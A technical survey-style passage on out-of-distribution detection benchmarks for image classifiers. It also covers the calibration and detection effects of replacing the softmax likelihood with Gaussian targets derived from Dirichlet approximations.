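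For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUC is 4.3 points higher on SVHN than on CIFAR-100. The difference in FPR95 is much larger. To catch 95% of the CIFAR-100 images, the detector must also flag 53% of CIFAR-10 images, which would make it useless for most purposes. For SVHN, it must flag 26%. The AUC on CIFAR-100 is nearly 13 points below perfect, so pickup trucks can explain only a small part of that gap.

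Not all far tests are easier than the near ones. Scene photographs, a far test, have an AUC of 88.9, which makes them about as hard to detect as Tiny ImageNet. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, the far group is instead harder on average, with an AUC of 77.8 compared with 80.3 for the near group. SVHN and CIFAR-10 are about equally hard for this classifier, with AUCs within 0.1 points of each other.

The groups are based on how the images look to a person, but the maximum probability depends on the features the classifier has learned. A house number contains edges, curves and patches of color that may also help tell objects apart. The CIFAR-100 classifier also classifies only 77% of its test images correctly, so class overlap probably adds to the difficulty.

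The FPR95 of 26 on SVHN is not comparable with the 48 that Liu and colleagues reported, because they treated in-distribution images as positive. The two tests have almost the same AUC.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between networks. On SVHN, the AUC had a standard deviation of 0.5 points across the three official networks, while Fang and colleagues found 2.5 points across ten networks of the same depth. FPR95 is less stable, with a standard deviation of 6.0 points on CIFAR-100, so a drop from 53 to 48 might reflect variation between networks rather than a better method.

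### Newer detectors and the data they use

Wang and Xiao also reran many other detectors on the official networks. LogitGap, a 2025 score based on the logits, had an average AUC of 88.7 on the near group and 91.9 on the far group. CADRef, also from 2025, compares an image's features with those of its predicted class, and scored 89.0 and 91.5. Both improve on the maximum probability by about a point. KNN (*k* nearest neighbors), an older detector, scored higher than both, with 90.6 and 93.0. It measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest stored features of training images.

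These reruns don't always give the same results, even with fixed networks. For RMDS, a detector based on distances to class averages, Zhang and colleagues report 89.8 on the near group and Wang and Xiao report 86.2, although their figures for the same detector on CIFAR-100 classifiers agree exactly. The 3.6-point difference is larger than most of the improvements from newer detectors.

Changing the training brings larger gains. LogitNorm, which rescales the logits to a fixed length during training, reached 92.3 and 96.7 without extra images. *Outlier exposure*, which trains the network to make uncertain predictions on unfamiliar photographs, reached 94.8 and 96.0. These photographs came from 597 ImageNet classes that do not occur in the test data. Zhang and colleagues found that such outliers help mainly when they resemble the test images. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, outlier exposure raised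 the near average from 80.3 to 88.3, but the far average only from 77.8 to 81.4.

*OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) learns from the test images by keeping a running list of features from the most suspicious ones seen so far. A new image scores lower if it resembles those and higher if it resembles the training images. With the official CIFAR-10 networks, which were not retrained, the method scored 91.0 on the near group and 95.8 on the far group. With CIFAR-100 classifiers, it averaged 93.6 on the far group, compared with 82.4 for KNN. House numbers look alike, so once a few are on the list, the rest are easier to detect. A system that rarely encounters out-of-distribution images would gain much less.

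The FPR95 values in that paper may not follow its own definition of the metric. Yang and colleagues define FPR95 with in-distribution images as positive, but their value for the maximum logit on the near group, 61.32, is the one that Wang and Xiao report with OOD images as positive.

| Detector | Near AUC | Far AUC | What it uses besides an ordinary trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | Nothing |
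| LogitGap | 88.7 | 91.9 | No outlier images |
| CADRef | 89.0 | 91.5 | Training features |
| KNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | Stored training features |
| OODD | 91.0 | 95.8 | Training features and unlabeled test images |
| LogitNorm | 92.3 | 96.7 | Different training |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | Different training and outside photographs |

A higher average AUC can come from easier tests. Regmi (2024), in *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, reports an average AUC of 98.3 for ASCOOD with a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 91.1 for the maximum probability. ASCOOD makes its own outliers by altering the pixels that matter most for recognizing each training image, and trains the network to be unsure about the altered images. It needs no outside photographs and barely changes the accuracy. But the average covers MNIST, SVHN, textures and two sets of scenes, not CIFAR-100, so it doesn't measure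 performance on the near test.

The highest scores on the standard pairs come from networks pretrained on much larger datasets. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2022) cites a pretrained vision transformer with an AUC of over 99.5 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and about 96 with CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The second pair reverses the usual near test, and this direction is harder for the small networks above. Pretraining also makes "unfamiliar" harder to define, because the pretraining images may include the kinds of object that the test treats as new.

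Vision-language models take this further. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions from 400 million examples collected from the internet. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, use it to compare each image with the names of the known classes and with 2,000 other words or phrases chosen to be unlike them. Let $a_i$ be the image's similarity to the $i$-th known class name, $b_j$ its similarity to the $j$-th unrelated text, and $T$ a temperature. The basic score is

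$$S(x)=\frac{\sum_i \exp(a_i/T)}{\sum_i \exp(a_i/T)+\sum_j \exp(b_j/T)}$$

The unrelated texts can take a share of the total, giving the softmax a "none of these" option that it ordinarily lacks. The full method, InterNeg, also adds texts derived from suspicious test images and uses 16 training images per class to select its texts. On ImageNet it scored 82.2 on the near group and 96.7 on the far group. In OpenOOD, the maximum probability of a standard 50-layer network scored 76.0 and 85.2.

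Size alone does not ensure good results on the near test. Xu and colleagues also list MCM, which applies the maximum softmax probability to CLIP's similarities with the known class names only. It scored 84.8 on the far group and 60.1 on the near group. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that CLIP clearly outperformed an ordinary classifier on far images but not on near ones. DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images, did better than the ordinary classifier on both.

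### Why an exact input density fails on house numbers

Nalisnick and colleagues found that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 can give house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10's own images. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and used its density as the score. The AUC on SVHN was 0.095, which means that when one image was drawn from each dataset, the house number had the higher density about nine times in ten.

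The calculation was exact. PixelCNN++ goes through the pixel values $x_1,\dots,x_D$ in order and predicts each from the ones before it, so the logarithm of the density is a sum:

$$\log p(x)=\sum_{d=1}^{D}\log p(x_d\mid x_1,\dots,x_{d-1})$$

A 32 by 32 color image has 3,072 such values. The next value is easier to guess from its neighbors in a flat patch of wall than in fur or leaves. Suppose the model gives the correct value a probability of 0.5 in flat areas and 0.02 in detailed ones. An image that is 80% flat then has a log density of about −4,100, and one that is 30% flat has about −9,100. The model therefore assigns a much higher density to the simpler image, regardless of what it shows.

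The same thing happens in a model with no notion of neighbors. Treat the 3,072 values as independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1:

$$\log p(x)=-\tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi-\tfrac12\sum_{d=1}^{D}x_d^2$$

For an image drawn from this model, the sum of squares is close to 3,072. For an image from another source with half the variance, it is close to 1,536, so the log density is about 768 higher. The log density of the model's own images varies by only about 39, so nearly every low-contrast image has a higher density than nearly every image drawn from the model. A uniform gray image has the highest density of all, but the model would almost never generate anything like it. There are vastly more varied images than plain ones, and the varied images together hold nearly all the probability.

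Ren and colleagues looked for this effect in grayscale images. A model trained on the clothing in Fashion MNIST gave handwritten digits higher densities than clothing, with an AUC of 0.089. An image's density correlated strongly (0.85) with its share of black background pixels, which is larger for digits than for clothing. Maps of individual pixels showed that the background contributed most of the density.

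Their remedy is to measure the effect of the background and subtract it. They trained a second model of the same design on damaged copies of the training images, in which a random share of the pixel values, usually 10% to 20%, had been replaced with other values. The damage destroys much of the structure of the objects but leaves the general statistics of the images. The new score compares the original model $p_\theta$ with this background model $p_{\theta_0}$:

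$$\text{LLR}(x)=\log p_\theta(x)-\log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

If both models predict the plain areas equally well, those areas cancel, and the score depends on what the original model learned about objects. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the likelihood ratio raised the AUC from 0.095 to 0.931. Ren and colleagues chose its settings using grayscale versions of CIFAR-10 images as stand-in OOD data, so they did not tune it on SVHN.

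The improvement supports their explanation, although they showed the role of the background directly only for clothing and digits. The improvement doesn't show that a density is better than a classifier for this pair, because the maximum probability already has an AUC of 91.5 on the official networks, and the reported uncertainty in the ratio's AUC is 3.2 points.

Simply reversing the sign of the original score, so that images with too high a density are flagged, would have worked almost as well on this pair, raising the AUC from 0.095 to 0.905. But this requires knowing in advance that the unfamiliar images will be simpler than the familiar ones, and a detector built this way would accept unfamiliar images full of detail.

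### Do the standard pairs predict performance in use?

Mukhoti and colleagues object that the choice of dataset pairs is largely arbitrary and that success on them is not guaranteed to carry over to real applications. For example, a deployed classifier of ten kinds of animal and vehicle is unlikely to encounter house numbers.

Results on more realistic data partly support this objection. Ren and colleagues built a test from bacterial DNA, with ten classes discovered before 2011 as the training data and 60 discovered after 2016 as the OOD data. A laboratory could face this problem because researchers keep discovering new bacteria. On clothing against digits, the best existing method had been a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, with an AUC of 94.2. This distance measures how far an input's features lie from each class's average, allowing for their spread. On the DNA, the same detector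 scored 52.5, hardly better than guessing. The maximum probability fell less, from 73.4 to 63.4, and so scored higher than the Mahalanobis detector on the DNA.

Regmi found a similar reversal with photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, LogitNorm and a method that trains networks to recognize rotated images both averaged AUCs above 96, 5 points better than the maximum probability. When the training data were pictures of cars and the OOD images closely resembled them, both methods scored about 85, below the maximum probability's 87.

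The standard pairs also omit covariate shift, in which known classes appear under new conditions. Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and newly collected photographs of known classes to the in-distribution side of their ImageNet test. The AUC of the maximum probability fell from 76.0 to 60.8 on the near group and from 85.2 to 72.3 on the far group. A detector that looks adequate on CIFAR-10 against SVHN could therefore often reject blurry images of known classes in use.

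Mukhoti and colleagues also object that "near" and "far" have no definition independent of the model. They propose that near images should look similar to the training data but mean something different. They train an image generator to produce such images, rewarding it for visual similarity to the training images and for disagreement within an ensemble of classifiers. The DNA test has a more natural scale, because biologists can measure the genetic distance between two bacteria without a classifier. Classes further from the training data tended to be easier to detect, but the correlation between distance and AUC was only 0.57 for the likelihood ratio and 0.28 for an ensemble of 20 classifiers.

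Their third complaint is that the benchmarks are saturated, since an AUC of 99.5 leaves almost nothing to improve. This is true for large pretrained networks, but a small network trained only on CIFAR-10 still misranks about one in eight pairs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images.

The best evidence against the critics comes from the same paper. Deep ensembles and vision transformers did worse on the generated images than on the standard datasets, but models that did better on one kind of test also tended to do better on the other. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on ImageNet, where detectors with a higher AUC on far images usually also had a higher AUC on near images. The standard pairs may therefore exaggerate how good detectors are but still rank them sensibly. This evidence only partly answers the critics, because agreement between two laboratory tests does not show that either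 predicts performance in use, and the ranking did change in the DNA and car results.

Small images also make it practical to train the same network many times and change one thing at a time. OpenOOD has three runs per method on CIFAR-10 but only one on the full ImageNet. HMC already takes a great deal of compute on CIFAR-10 and would take far more on larger images. CIFAR-100 and SVHN are therefore reasonable tests of whether a change in the likelihood or the posterior affects detection at all, but they are poor guides to how much it would matter in a hospital or a car.

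## Replacing the softmax likelihood with Gaussians

A network's likelihood determines what logits it learns to produce, so changing the likelihood can change the maximum probability even with the same architecture and training images. The Gaussian replacement that Bui studied gives each logit a fixed target and is intended to make Bayesian inference require little computation.

### What a Gaussian likelihood makes possible

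Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by a likelihood. When both are Gaussian in the unknown quantity, their product is also Gaussian, and its mean and variance can be computed with linear algebra. A Gaussian prior times a softmax likelihood has no such closed form, so the modeler has to approximate the posterior or sample from it.

Gaussian processes, which put a distribution directly on functions, show the benefit most clearly. The *kernel* $k(x,x')$ sets how strongly a function's values at two inputs vary together. Let $K$ hold the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, $k_*$ those between a new input $x_*$ and the training inputs, $t$ the training targets, and $\Sigma$ a diagonal matrix of noise variances. The function's value at $x_*$ then has a Gaussian posterior with

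$$\text{mean}=k_*^{\top}(K+\Sigma)^{-1}t,\qquad \text{variance}=k(x_*,x_*)-k_*^{\top}(K+\Sigma)^{-1}k_*$$

A classifier needs about one such function per class. The computation required still grows with the cube of the number of training examples (Williams, Tetali and colleagues, 2026, *Simplex-to-Euclidean Bijection for Conjugate and Calibrated Multiclass Gaussian Process Classification*). Researchers therefore summarize large datasets with a few hundred representative inputs.

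The other common use is a Bayesian last layer. The modeler freezes the rest of the network and keeps a Gaussian posterior, with mean $m$ and covariance $A$, over the weights that produce one logit. When an image with features $z$ and target $t$ arrives, the update is

$$m\leftarrow m+\frac{Az}{\sigma^2+z^{\top}Az}\,(t-z^{\top}m),\qquad A\leftarrow A-\frac{Azz^{\top}A}{\sigma^2+z^{\top}Az}$$

Suppose there is one feature, with $m=0$, $A=1$ and noise variance $\sigma^2=1$. An image with feature 2 and target 1 moves the mean to 0.4 and shrinks the variance to 0.2. The model can then discard the image, because $m$ and $A$ contain all the information it uses from the image.

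*Kalman Filter for Online Classification of Non-Stationary Data* (Titsias, Galashov and colleagues, 2023) applies this update to streams of images, with an extra step that reduces the weight of old evidence over time. The method is fast partly because all classes have the same noise variance and so can share one covariance matrix. The noise in the targets described below depends on the label, so each class needs its own matrix. With 512 features and 10 classes, that means ten 512 by 512 matrices instead of one.

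Bui tested the approach on movie reviews with active learning, acquiring 200 labels one at a time and updating the model after each. A full run took seconds on a laptop, while approximate inference with the exact likelihood did not work reliably.

The remaining step, averaging the softmax over Gaussian logits, has no closed form, as *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* explains. The usual solution is again to average the probabilities over samples from the posterior.

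### Regression on one-hot labels

The simplest targets are the labels, written as *one-hot* vectors with 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. With equal noise for all classes, maximizing the Gaussian likelihood means minimizing the squared error. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy in Classification Tasks*, found that networks trained this way were about as accurate as those trained with cross-entropy, or better, although cross-entropy was slightly more accurate on images. On CIFAR-10, Bui's 18-layer residual network reached 91.2% accuracy with one-hot regression and 93.5% with cross-entropy.

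The outputs of such a network already estimate probabilities. In *Dirichlet-based Gaussian Processes for Large-scale Calibrated Classification*, Milios, Camoriano and colleagues (2018) note that this kind of regression converges to the true class probabilities with unlimited data. With limited data, however, an output can be below 0 or above 1.

Applying a softmax guarantees valid probabilities but distorts them. Even a network that hits its ten targets perfectly gets a top probability of only

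$$\frac{e^1}{e^1+9e^0}=\frac{2.718}{11.718}=0.23$$

Titsias and colleagues used one-hot targets and found that multiplying the logits by a learned factor before applying the softmax greatly improved the probabilities. This may be because the scaling makes the softmax less flat. In the calculation above, a factor of 5 would raise the probability from 0.23 to 0.94.

### From a label to a Gaussian for each logit

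Milios and colleagues proposed targets that suit the softmax better. Bui follows the same route and compares several ways of taking its last step.

The derivation first treats a label as a count. An image labeled "cat" counts as one observation of cat and zero of each other class. The unknown is the image's vector of class probabilities $\pi=(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K)$.

The next step gives $\pi$ a *Dirichlet* prior. A Dirichlet is a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one, with a positive parameter $a_k$ for each class and a density proportional to $\prod_k \pi_k^{a_k-1}$. Updating it requires only addition, because each observation of a class adds 1 to that class's parameter. If every parameter starts at a small number $\alpha$, then after one label

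$$a_k=\begin{cases}1+\alpha & \text{for the labeled class}\\ \alpha & \text{for every other class}\end{cases}$$

The average of $\pi_k$ under a Dirichlet is $a_k$ divided by the sum of all the parameters. For the labeled class this is $(1+\alpha)/(1+K\alpha)$.

The class probabilities still depend on each other because they must sum to one. However, a draw from the Dirichlet can be built from independent variables, which is a standard result. Each class $k$ has an independent variable $\omega_k$ drawn from a *Gamma* distribution, a distribution over positive numbers, with shape $a_k$ and rate 1. Dividing each $\omega_k$ by the sum over all classes gives a draw from the Dirichlet.

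Finally, let $u_k=\log\omega_k$. The probabilities are then

$$\pi_k=\frac{\omega_k}{\sum_j\omega_j}=\frac{\exp u_k}{\sum_j\exp u_j}$$

This is the softmax, so the $u_k$ correspond to logits. Each one can be any real number, as a Gaussian variable can, and changing variables in the Gamma density gives

$$p(u_k)\propto\exp\!\big(a_k u_k-e^{u_k}\big)$$

Replacing this density with a Gaussian $\mathcal N(u_k;m_k,v_k)$ gives the logit a target $m_k$ and a noise variance $v_k$. This is the first approximation to the Dirichlet in the derivation. When $a_k$ is small, the density is lopsided. It drops abruptly on the right, where the $e^{u}$ term dominates, but on the left it falls only by a factor of $e$ every $1/a_k$ units, or every 10 units when $a_k=0.1$. A symmetric Gaussian cannot reproduce this shape, so different ways of fitting one give very different targets.

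### Four ways to fit the Gaussian

Write $a$ for the Gamma shape, which is either $1+\alpha$ or $\alpha$. The four schemes are:

| Scheme | What it matches | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace matching | Peak and curvature of the density of $u$ | $\log a$ | $1/a$ |
| Variational matching | Closest Gaussian to the density of $u$, by $\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)$ | $\log a-\frac{1}{2a}$ | $1/a$ |
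| Moment matching | Mean and variance of $u$ | $\Psi(a)$ | $\Psi'(a)$ |
| Log-normal matching | Mean and variance of $\omega=e^u$ | $\log a-\frac12 v$ | $v=\log(1+1/a)$ |

Hobbhahn and Hennig (2021) introduced the first scheme, Laplace matching, in *Laplace Matching for fast Approximate Inference in Latent Gaussian Models*, building on a 1998 idea of David MacKay's. The log density of $u=\log\omega$ is $au-e^u$ plus a constant. Its slope, $a-e^u$, is zero at $u=\log a$, where its second derivative is $-a$, so the fitted Gaussian has mean $\log a$ and variance $1/a$. Taking logarithms first is necessary because, for $a<1$, the density of $\omega$ grows without limit as $\omega$ approaches zero and has no peak to fit. The transformation took less than a tenth of a second on every dataset they tried. Laplace matching is separate from the Laplace approximation of a network's weights, which fits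 a Gaussian to the posterior.

Hobbhahn and Hennig's multi-class version subtracts the average target and lets the noise be correlated between classes, while Bui keeps the classes independent. Subtracting the same number from every target doesn't change the softmax, so both versions have the same target probabilities.

Variational matching minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. With $q$ as the Gaussian and $p$ as the true density of $u$, the quantity to minimize is, up to a constant,

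$$-\tfrac12\log v-a\,m+\exp\!\big(m+\tfrac12 v\big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives $\exp(m+v/2)=a$. Doing the same for $v$ gives $v=1/a$, and substituting this into the first equation gives the mean $m$.

Moment matching minimizes the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q)$, by giving the Gaussian the same mean and variance as $u$. The mean is given by the digamma function $\Psi$, which is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function, and the variance is given by $\Psi'$, the derivative of $\Psi$.

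Milios and colleagues matched the moments before taking the logarithm. They approximated the Gamma variable, whose mean and variance are both $a$, with a log-normal variable that has the same mean and variance. The last row shows the logarithm of this log-normal variable, which is Gaussian.

### A case with ten classes

For a CIFAR-10 image with $\alpha=0.1$, the Gamma shape is 1.1 for the true class and 0.1 for the other nine. The last column below is the top probability when every logit equals its target:

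| Scheme | Target, true class | Target, other classes | Variance, true class | Variance, other classes | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1 | 0 | Equal | Equal | 0.23 |
| Laplace | 0.095 | −2.303 | 0.91 | 10 | 0.55 |
| Log-normal | −0.228 | −3.502 | 0.65 | 2.40 | 0.75 |
| Variational | −0.359 | −7.303 | 0.91 | 10 | 0.99 |
| Moment | −0.424 | −10.424 | 1.43 | 101 | 0.9996 |

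With Laplace matching, exponentiating the targets returns the Gamma shape parameters, so the top probability is $1.1/(1.1+9\times0.1)=0.55$, the mean of the Dirichlet. It is this low because the prior adds 0.1 of a count for each of the ten classes, which totals one count, as much as the label adds.

The variational targets have the same variances as the Laplace ones, but their means are lower by half the variance. The mean drops by 0.45 for the true class and by 5 for each other class, so the gap between the true class's mean and the others grows from 2.4 to 6.9. Exponentiating the means gives 0.698 for the true class and 0.00067 for each other class, so the top probability is $0.698/(0.698+0.006)=0.99$.

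The shift compensates for noise. The average of $e^u$ for a Gaussian $u$ is $\exp(m+v/2)$, which equals the Gamma shape $a$ under both variational and log-normal matching. Including the noise therefore gives averages of 1.1 for the true class and 0.1 for each of the others, and normalizing them gives the true class a probability of 0.55 again. Much of the confidence of a network with one setting of the weights under these two schemes comes from learning only the means and leaving out the noise.

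Leaving the noise out is still better for prediction. Williams and colleagues tried both options with log-normal matching on a problem with three well-separated classes, drawing one sample per prediction. The classifier mislabeled 7.6% of the test points with the noise included and none without it.

### Training becomes weighted squared error

The negative logarithm of a Gaussian is a squared distance plus a constant. Training a single network with these targets therefore means minimizing

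$$\sum_n\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\big(f_k(x_n;w)-m_{nk}\big)^2}{2v_{nk}}$$

together with any penalty on large weights. The weight on each error is $1/v$. With Laplace or variational matching at $\alpha=0.1$, it is 1.1 for the true class and 0.1 for each of the others, so the true class counts eleven times as much. The ratio is about 4 for log-normal matching and 71 for moment matching.

A squared error penalizes a logit for overshooting its target as much as for falling short. Suppose all the logits are at their Laplace targets except the true class's, which is off by 2:

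| True-class logit | Top or true-class probability | Squared-error loss | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.905 (2 below target) | 0.14 | 2.2 | 1.95 |
| 0.095 (at target) | 0.55 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 2.095 (2 above target) | 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.11 |

Cross-entropy pushes the correct class's logit toward infinity, whereas squared error pulls each logit toward a specific value, as Hui, Belkin and Wright (2023) describe in *Cut your Losses with Squentropy*. With squared error, once the logits for an unusually clear photograph of a frog reach their targets, a more confident prediction does not reduce the loss.

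The new loss also determines the overall level of the logits, which cross-entropy does not constrain. If all the logits equal their Laplace targets, adding 5 to each raises the squared-error loss from 0 to 25 but doesn't change the cross-entropy.

### How the targets limit confidence

Because the loss discourages overshooting, the target probability acts as a soft ceiling on confidence. One can check this against the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. The ECE is at least the difference between overall accuracy and average confidence, so if average confidence stays at or below the ceiling, the ECE must be at least the accuracy minus the ceiling.

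Bui reports accuracy and ECE for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs. The ceilings below follow from the formulas above:

| Scheme | $\alpha$ | Ceiling | Accuracy | Accuracy minus ceiling | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | | 0.232 | 0.912 | 0.680 | 0.690 |
| Laplace | 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.922 | 0.372 | 0.394 |
| Laplace | 0.05 | 0.700 | 0.922 | 0.222 | 0.251 |
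| Laplace | 0.01 | 0.918 | 0.905 | Below zero | 0.072 |
| Log-normal | 0.1 | 0.746 | 0.936 | 0.191 | 0.217 |
| Log-normal | 0.05 | 0.884 | 0.938 | 0.053 | 0.087 |
| Log-normal | 0.01 | 0.988 | 0.938 | Below zero | 0.034 |
| Variational | 0.1 | 0.991 | 0.937 | Below zero | 0.040 |
| Moment | 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.924 | Below zero | 0.050 |
| Exact softmax | | None | 0.935 | | 0.040 |

Wherever the ceiling is below the accuracy, the reported error is only 0.01 to 0.03 above the predicted minimum. The large calibration errors of one-hot regression and Laplace matching thus come mostly from the chosen targets, which keep the network's confidence too low even though its predictions are usually right.

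Hui and colleagues provide an independent check. Their one-hot network for handwritten digits was 97.7% accurate and had an ECE of 75.0%, close to the 74.5% the ceiling predicts. For SST-2, a two-class set of movie-review sentences, the ceiling is $e/(e+1)=0.73$. With 94.0% accuracy, this predicts an ECE of 20.9%, and they report 19.8%. The match is poor on two other ten-class image sets. On STL-10 the ceiling predicts 69% and they report 40%, while on SVHN it predicts 44% and they report 65%. The calculation is therefore a good first explanation, but it does not hold for every network.

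Changing the target for the true class from 1 to 10 raises the one-hot ceiling to 0.9996 for ten classes. Hui and colleagues used this larger target on CIFAR-10, where squared error gave an ECE of 13.4%, against 10.0% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 12.7% and 17.9%. *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) also found smaller calibration errors with squared error than with cross-entropy, using networks with two hidden layers of 500 units, so squared error does not necessarily produce poor calibration.

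### Choosing $\alpha$

A smaller $\alpha$ concentrates the Dirichlet on the observed label, which brings it closer to the softmax likelihood and raises the ceiling. It also makes the density of $u$ more skewed, so the Gaussian fits it less well. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the log-normal target for the true class approaches −0.35, while the targets for the other classes go to minus infinity and their variances grow without limit.

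Very small values of $\alpha$ can spoil training. At $\alpha=0.01$, moment matching gives the nine wrong classes a target of about −101, and Bui's residual network reached an accuracy of only 37%. Variational matching gives them a target of −54.6, and accuracy was 91%, but the ECE rose to 0.27, compared with 0.04 at $\alpha=0.1$. A likely cause is that the network struggles to produce logits so far apart, while the large variances give errors on the wrong classes very little weight. A ceiling on the target probability can't be the cause, because that probability is practically 1 in both cases.

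Laplace matching has the opposite problem. Bui's main comparison uses it with $\alpha=0.05$, which gives an ECE of 0.25. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.01 reduced the ECE to 0.07 and the average cross-entropy on test images from 0.54 to 0.34, but it also reduced accuracy from 92.2% to 90.5%. Some of the scheme's poor calibration in the main comparison therefore comes from the choice of $\alpha$.

The ceiling also depends on the number of classes, because each class adds $\alpha$ to the total count. At $\alpha=0.1$, the Laplace ceiling is 0.55 for ten classes, 0.31 for 26 and 0.10 for a hundred, while the variational ceiling for a hundred classes is still 0.91. In Bui's Gaussian process experiments, Laplace matching had an ECE of 0.40 on a 26-class letter dataset, compared with 0.03 for each of the other three schemes.

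Milios and colleagues found that no single value of $\alpha$ was best across datasets. They warn against choosing it by the Gaussian likelihood of the transformed targets, because a larger $\alpha$ moves the targets closer together and makes them easier to fit, even if the classifier doesn't improve. They pick the value with the lowest average cross-entropy on the training data, and Bui follows this advice. Milios and colleagues used values from 0.001 to 0.1, while Bui found that 0.1 to 0.2 generally worked well.

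Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization*, show the effect on a Gaussian process with 14 training points and two classes. At 0.001 and 0.01, the predicted probability closely followed the labels, and uncertainty grew mainly in the gaps between points. At 0.1, the curve was smoother and the probabilities moved toward 0.5, even near the data. *Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps* (2026) uses the log-normal targets and then corrects the probabilities by tuning a temperature on held-out data.

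Williams and colleagues avoid the Gamma approximation. They mix the one-hot label with an even split across the classes, giving the true class a probability of $\lambda+(1-\lambda)/K$, and convert the result into $K-1$ coordinates that map back to probabilities without loss. A Gaussian process then learns those coordinates by ordinary regression. The ceiling is the true class's smoothed label, 0.955 for ten classes and $\lambda=0.95$, so the designer sets it directly. On three small datasets, this method was as accurate as log-normal matching and slightly better calibrated. Williams and colleagues describe the overall gain as small.

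## What the Gaussian replacement costs in detection, and why

Networks trained on Gaussian targets can be as accurate and well calibrated as networks trained with cross-entropy but worse at detecting unfamiliar images. The main evidence is Bui's CIFAR-10 experiment, which compared six training losses on VGG-11, an older convolutional network with 11 layers, and ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network often used for CIFAR-10.

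### The CIFAR-10 experiment

The six losses were ordinary softmax cross-entropy, regression on one-hot labels, and the four schemes that match a Gaussian to each logit. Training lasted 200 passes through the data, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate that dropped every 40 passes. Bui trained ten networks for each combination of loss and design, then measured how well their scores separated CIFAR-10 test images from the test images of CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The averages, with AUC multiplied by 100, were:

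| Training loss | VGG-11 accuracy | VGG-11, CIFAR-100 AUC | VGG-11, SVHN AUC | ResNet-18 accuracy | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 AUC | ResNet-18, SVHN AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 91.05 | 84.8 | 85.8 | 93.53 | 87.5 | 88.1 |
| One-hot regression | 88.62 | 80.6 | 83.5 | 91.15 | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Log-normal matching | 91.33 | 80.1 | 82.6 | 93.79 | 78.8 | 78.2 |
| Moment matching | 89.66 | 80.3 | 84.7 | 92.35 | 80.9 | 85.0 |
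| Laplace matching | 89.63 | 81.8 | 84.3 | 92.24 | 79.8 | 79.0 |
| Variational matching | 91.22 | 80.8 | 83.7 | 93.70 | 79.6 | 81.1 |

Cross-entropy had the highest AUC in all four columns. For ResNet-18, the Gaussian losses scored 6.6 to 8.7 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 3.1 to 9.9 points lower on SVHN. For VGG-11, they scored 3.0 to 4.7 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 1.1 to 3.2 points lower on SVHN.

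Bui writes that the approximations "suffer slightly" in detection, which is fair for VGG-11 on SVHN but not for ResNet-18. With variational matching, the share of pairs of one CIFAR-10 and one CIFAR-100 image that ResNet-18 ranks wrongly rises from 12.5% to 20.4%. This 7.9-point loss in AUC is nearly twice the 4.3 points that LogitNorm, one of the better training methods in OpenOOD, gains on that benchmark's near-OOD group.

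The AUC drops on CIFAR-100 are too large to be chance, since no standard error there exceeds 0.2 points. The SVHN results for ResNet-18 are noisier, with standard errors of 0.3 points for cross-entropy and 1.0 to 1.2 for the Gaussian losses. Moment matching's 3.1-point drop on SVHN is about 2.7 times the standard error of the drop, and log-normal matching's 9.9-point drop is more than 9 times its standard error. These errors imply that the AUC of a single Gaussian-trained ResNet-18 on SVHN varies by more than 3 points from run to run, compared with about 1 point under cross-entropy.

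The cross-entropy networks had AUCs of 87.5 and 88.1, compared with 87.2 and 91.5 for the official OpenOOD networks, so an unusually strong baseline does not explain the gap.

How much the Gaussian replacement lowers AUC depends on the network. Under cross-entropy, moving from VGG-11 to ResNet-18 raised the AUC by 2.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.3 on SVHN. Under four of the five Gaussian losses, the same move lowered both AUCs, by as much as 5.3 points on SVHN. Under the fifth, moment matching, both rose by less than a point. Two designs are too few to tell whether depth, accuracy or something else about ResNet-18 makes it more sensitive to the loss.

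None of these networks has a posterior over its weights, so the losses in the table come from changing the training objective, not from approximating a posterior. Bui also trained Gaussian process classifiers, which do have a posterior, and measured their errors, likelihood and calibration, but did not test how well they detect unfamiliar inputs.

### An unclear detection score

Bui describes the detection score as the maximum predictive probability in the main text but as the maximum logit in the appendix. The AUCs in both places are the same to three decimals, so one description must be wrong.

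This probably matters little for the cross-entropy networks, since Liu and colleagues found similar AUCs on SVHN with the maximum probability and with the energy, which is usually close to the largest logit. The difference could be larger for the Gaussian-trained networks, because their loss fixes the overall level of the logits as well as the gaps between them.

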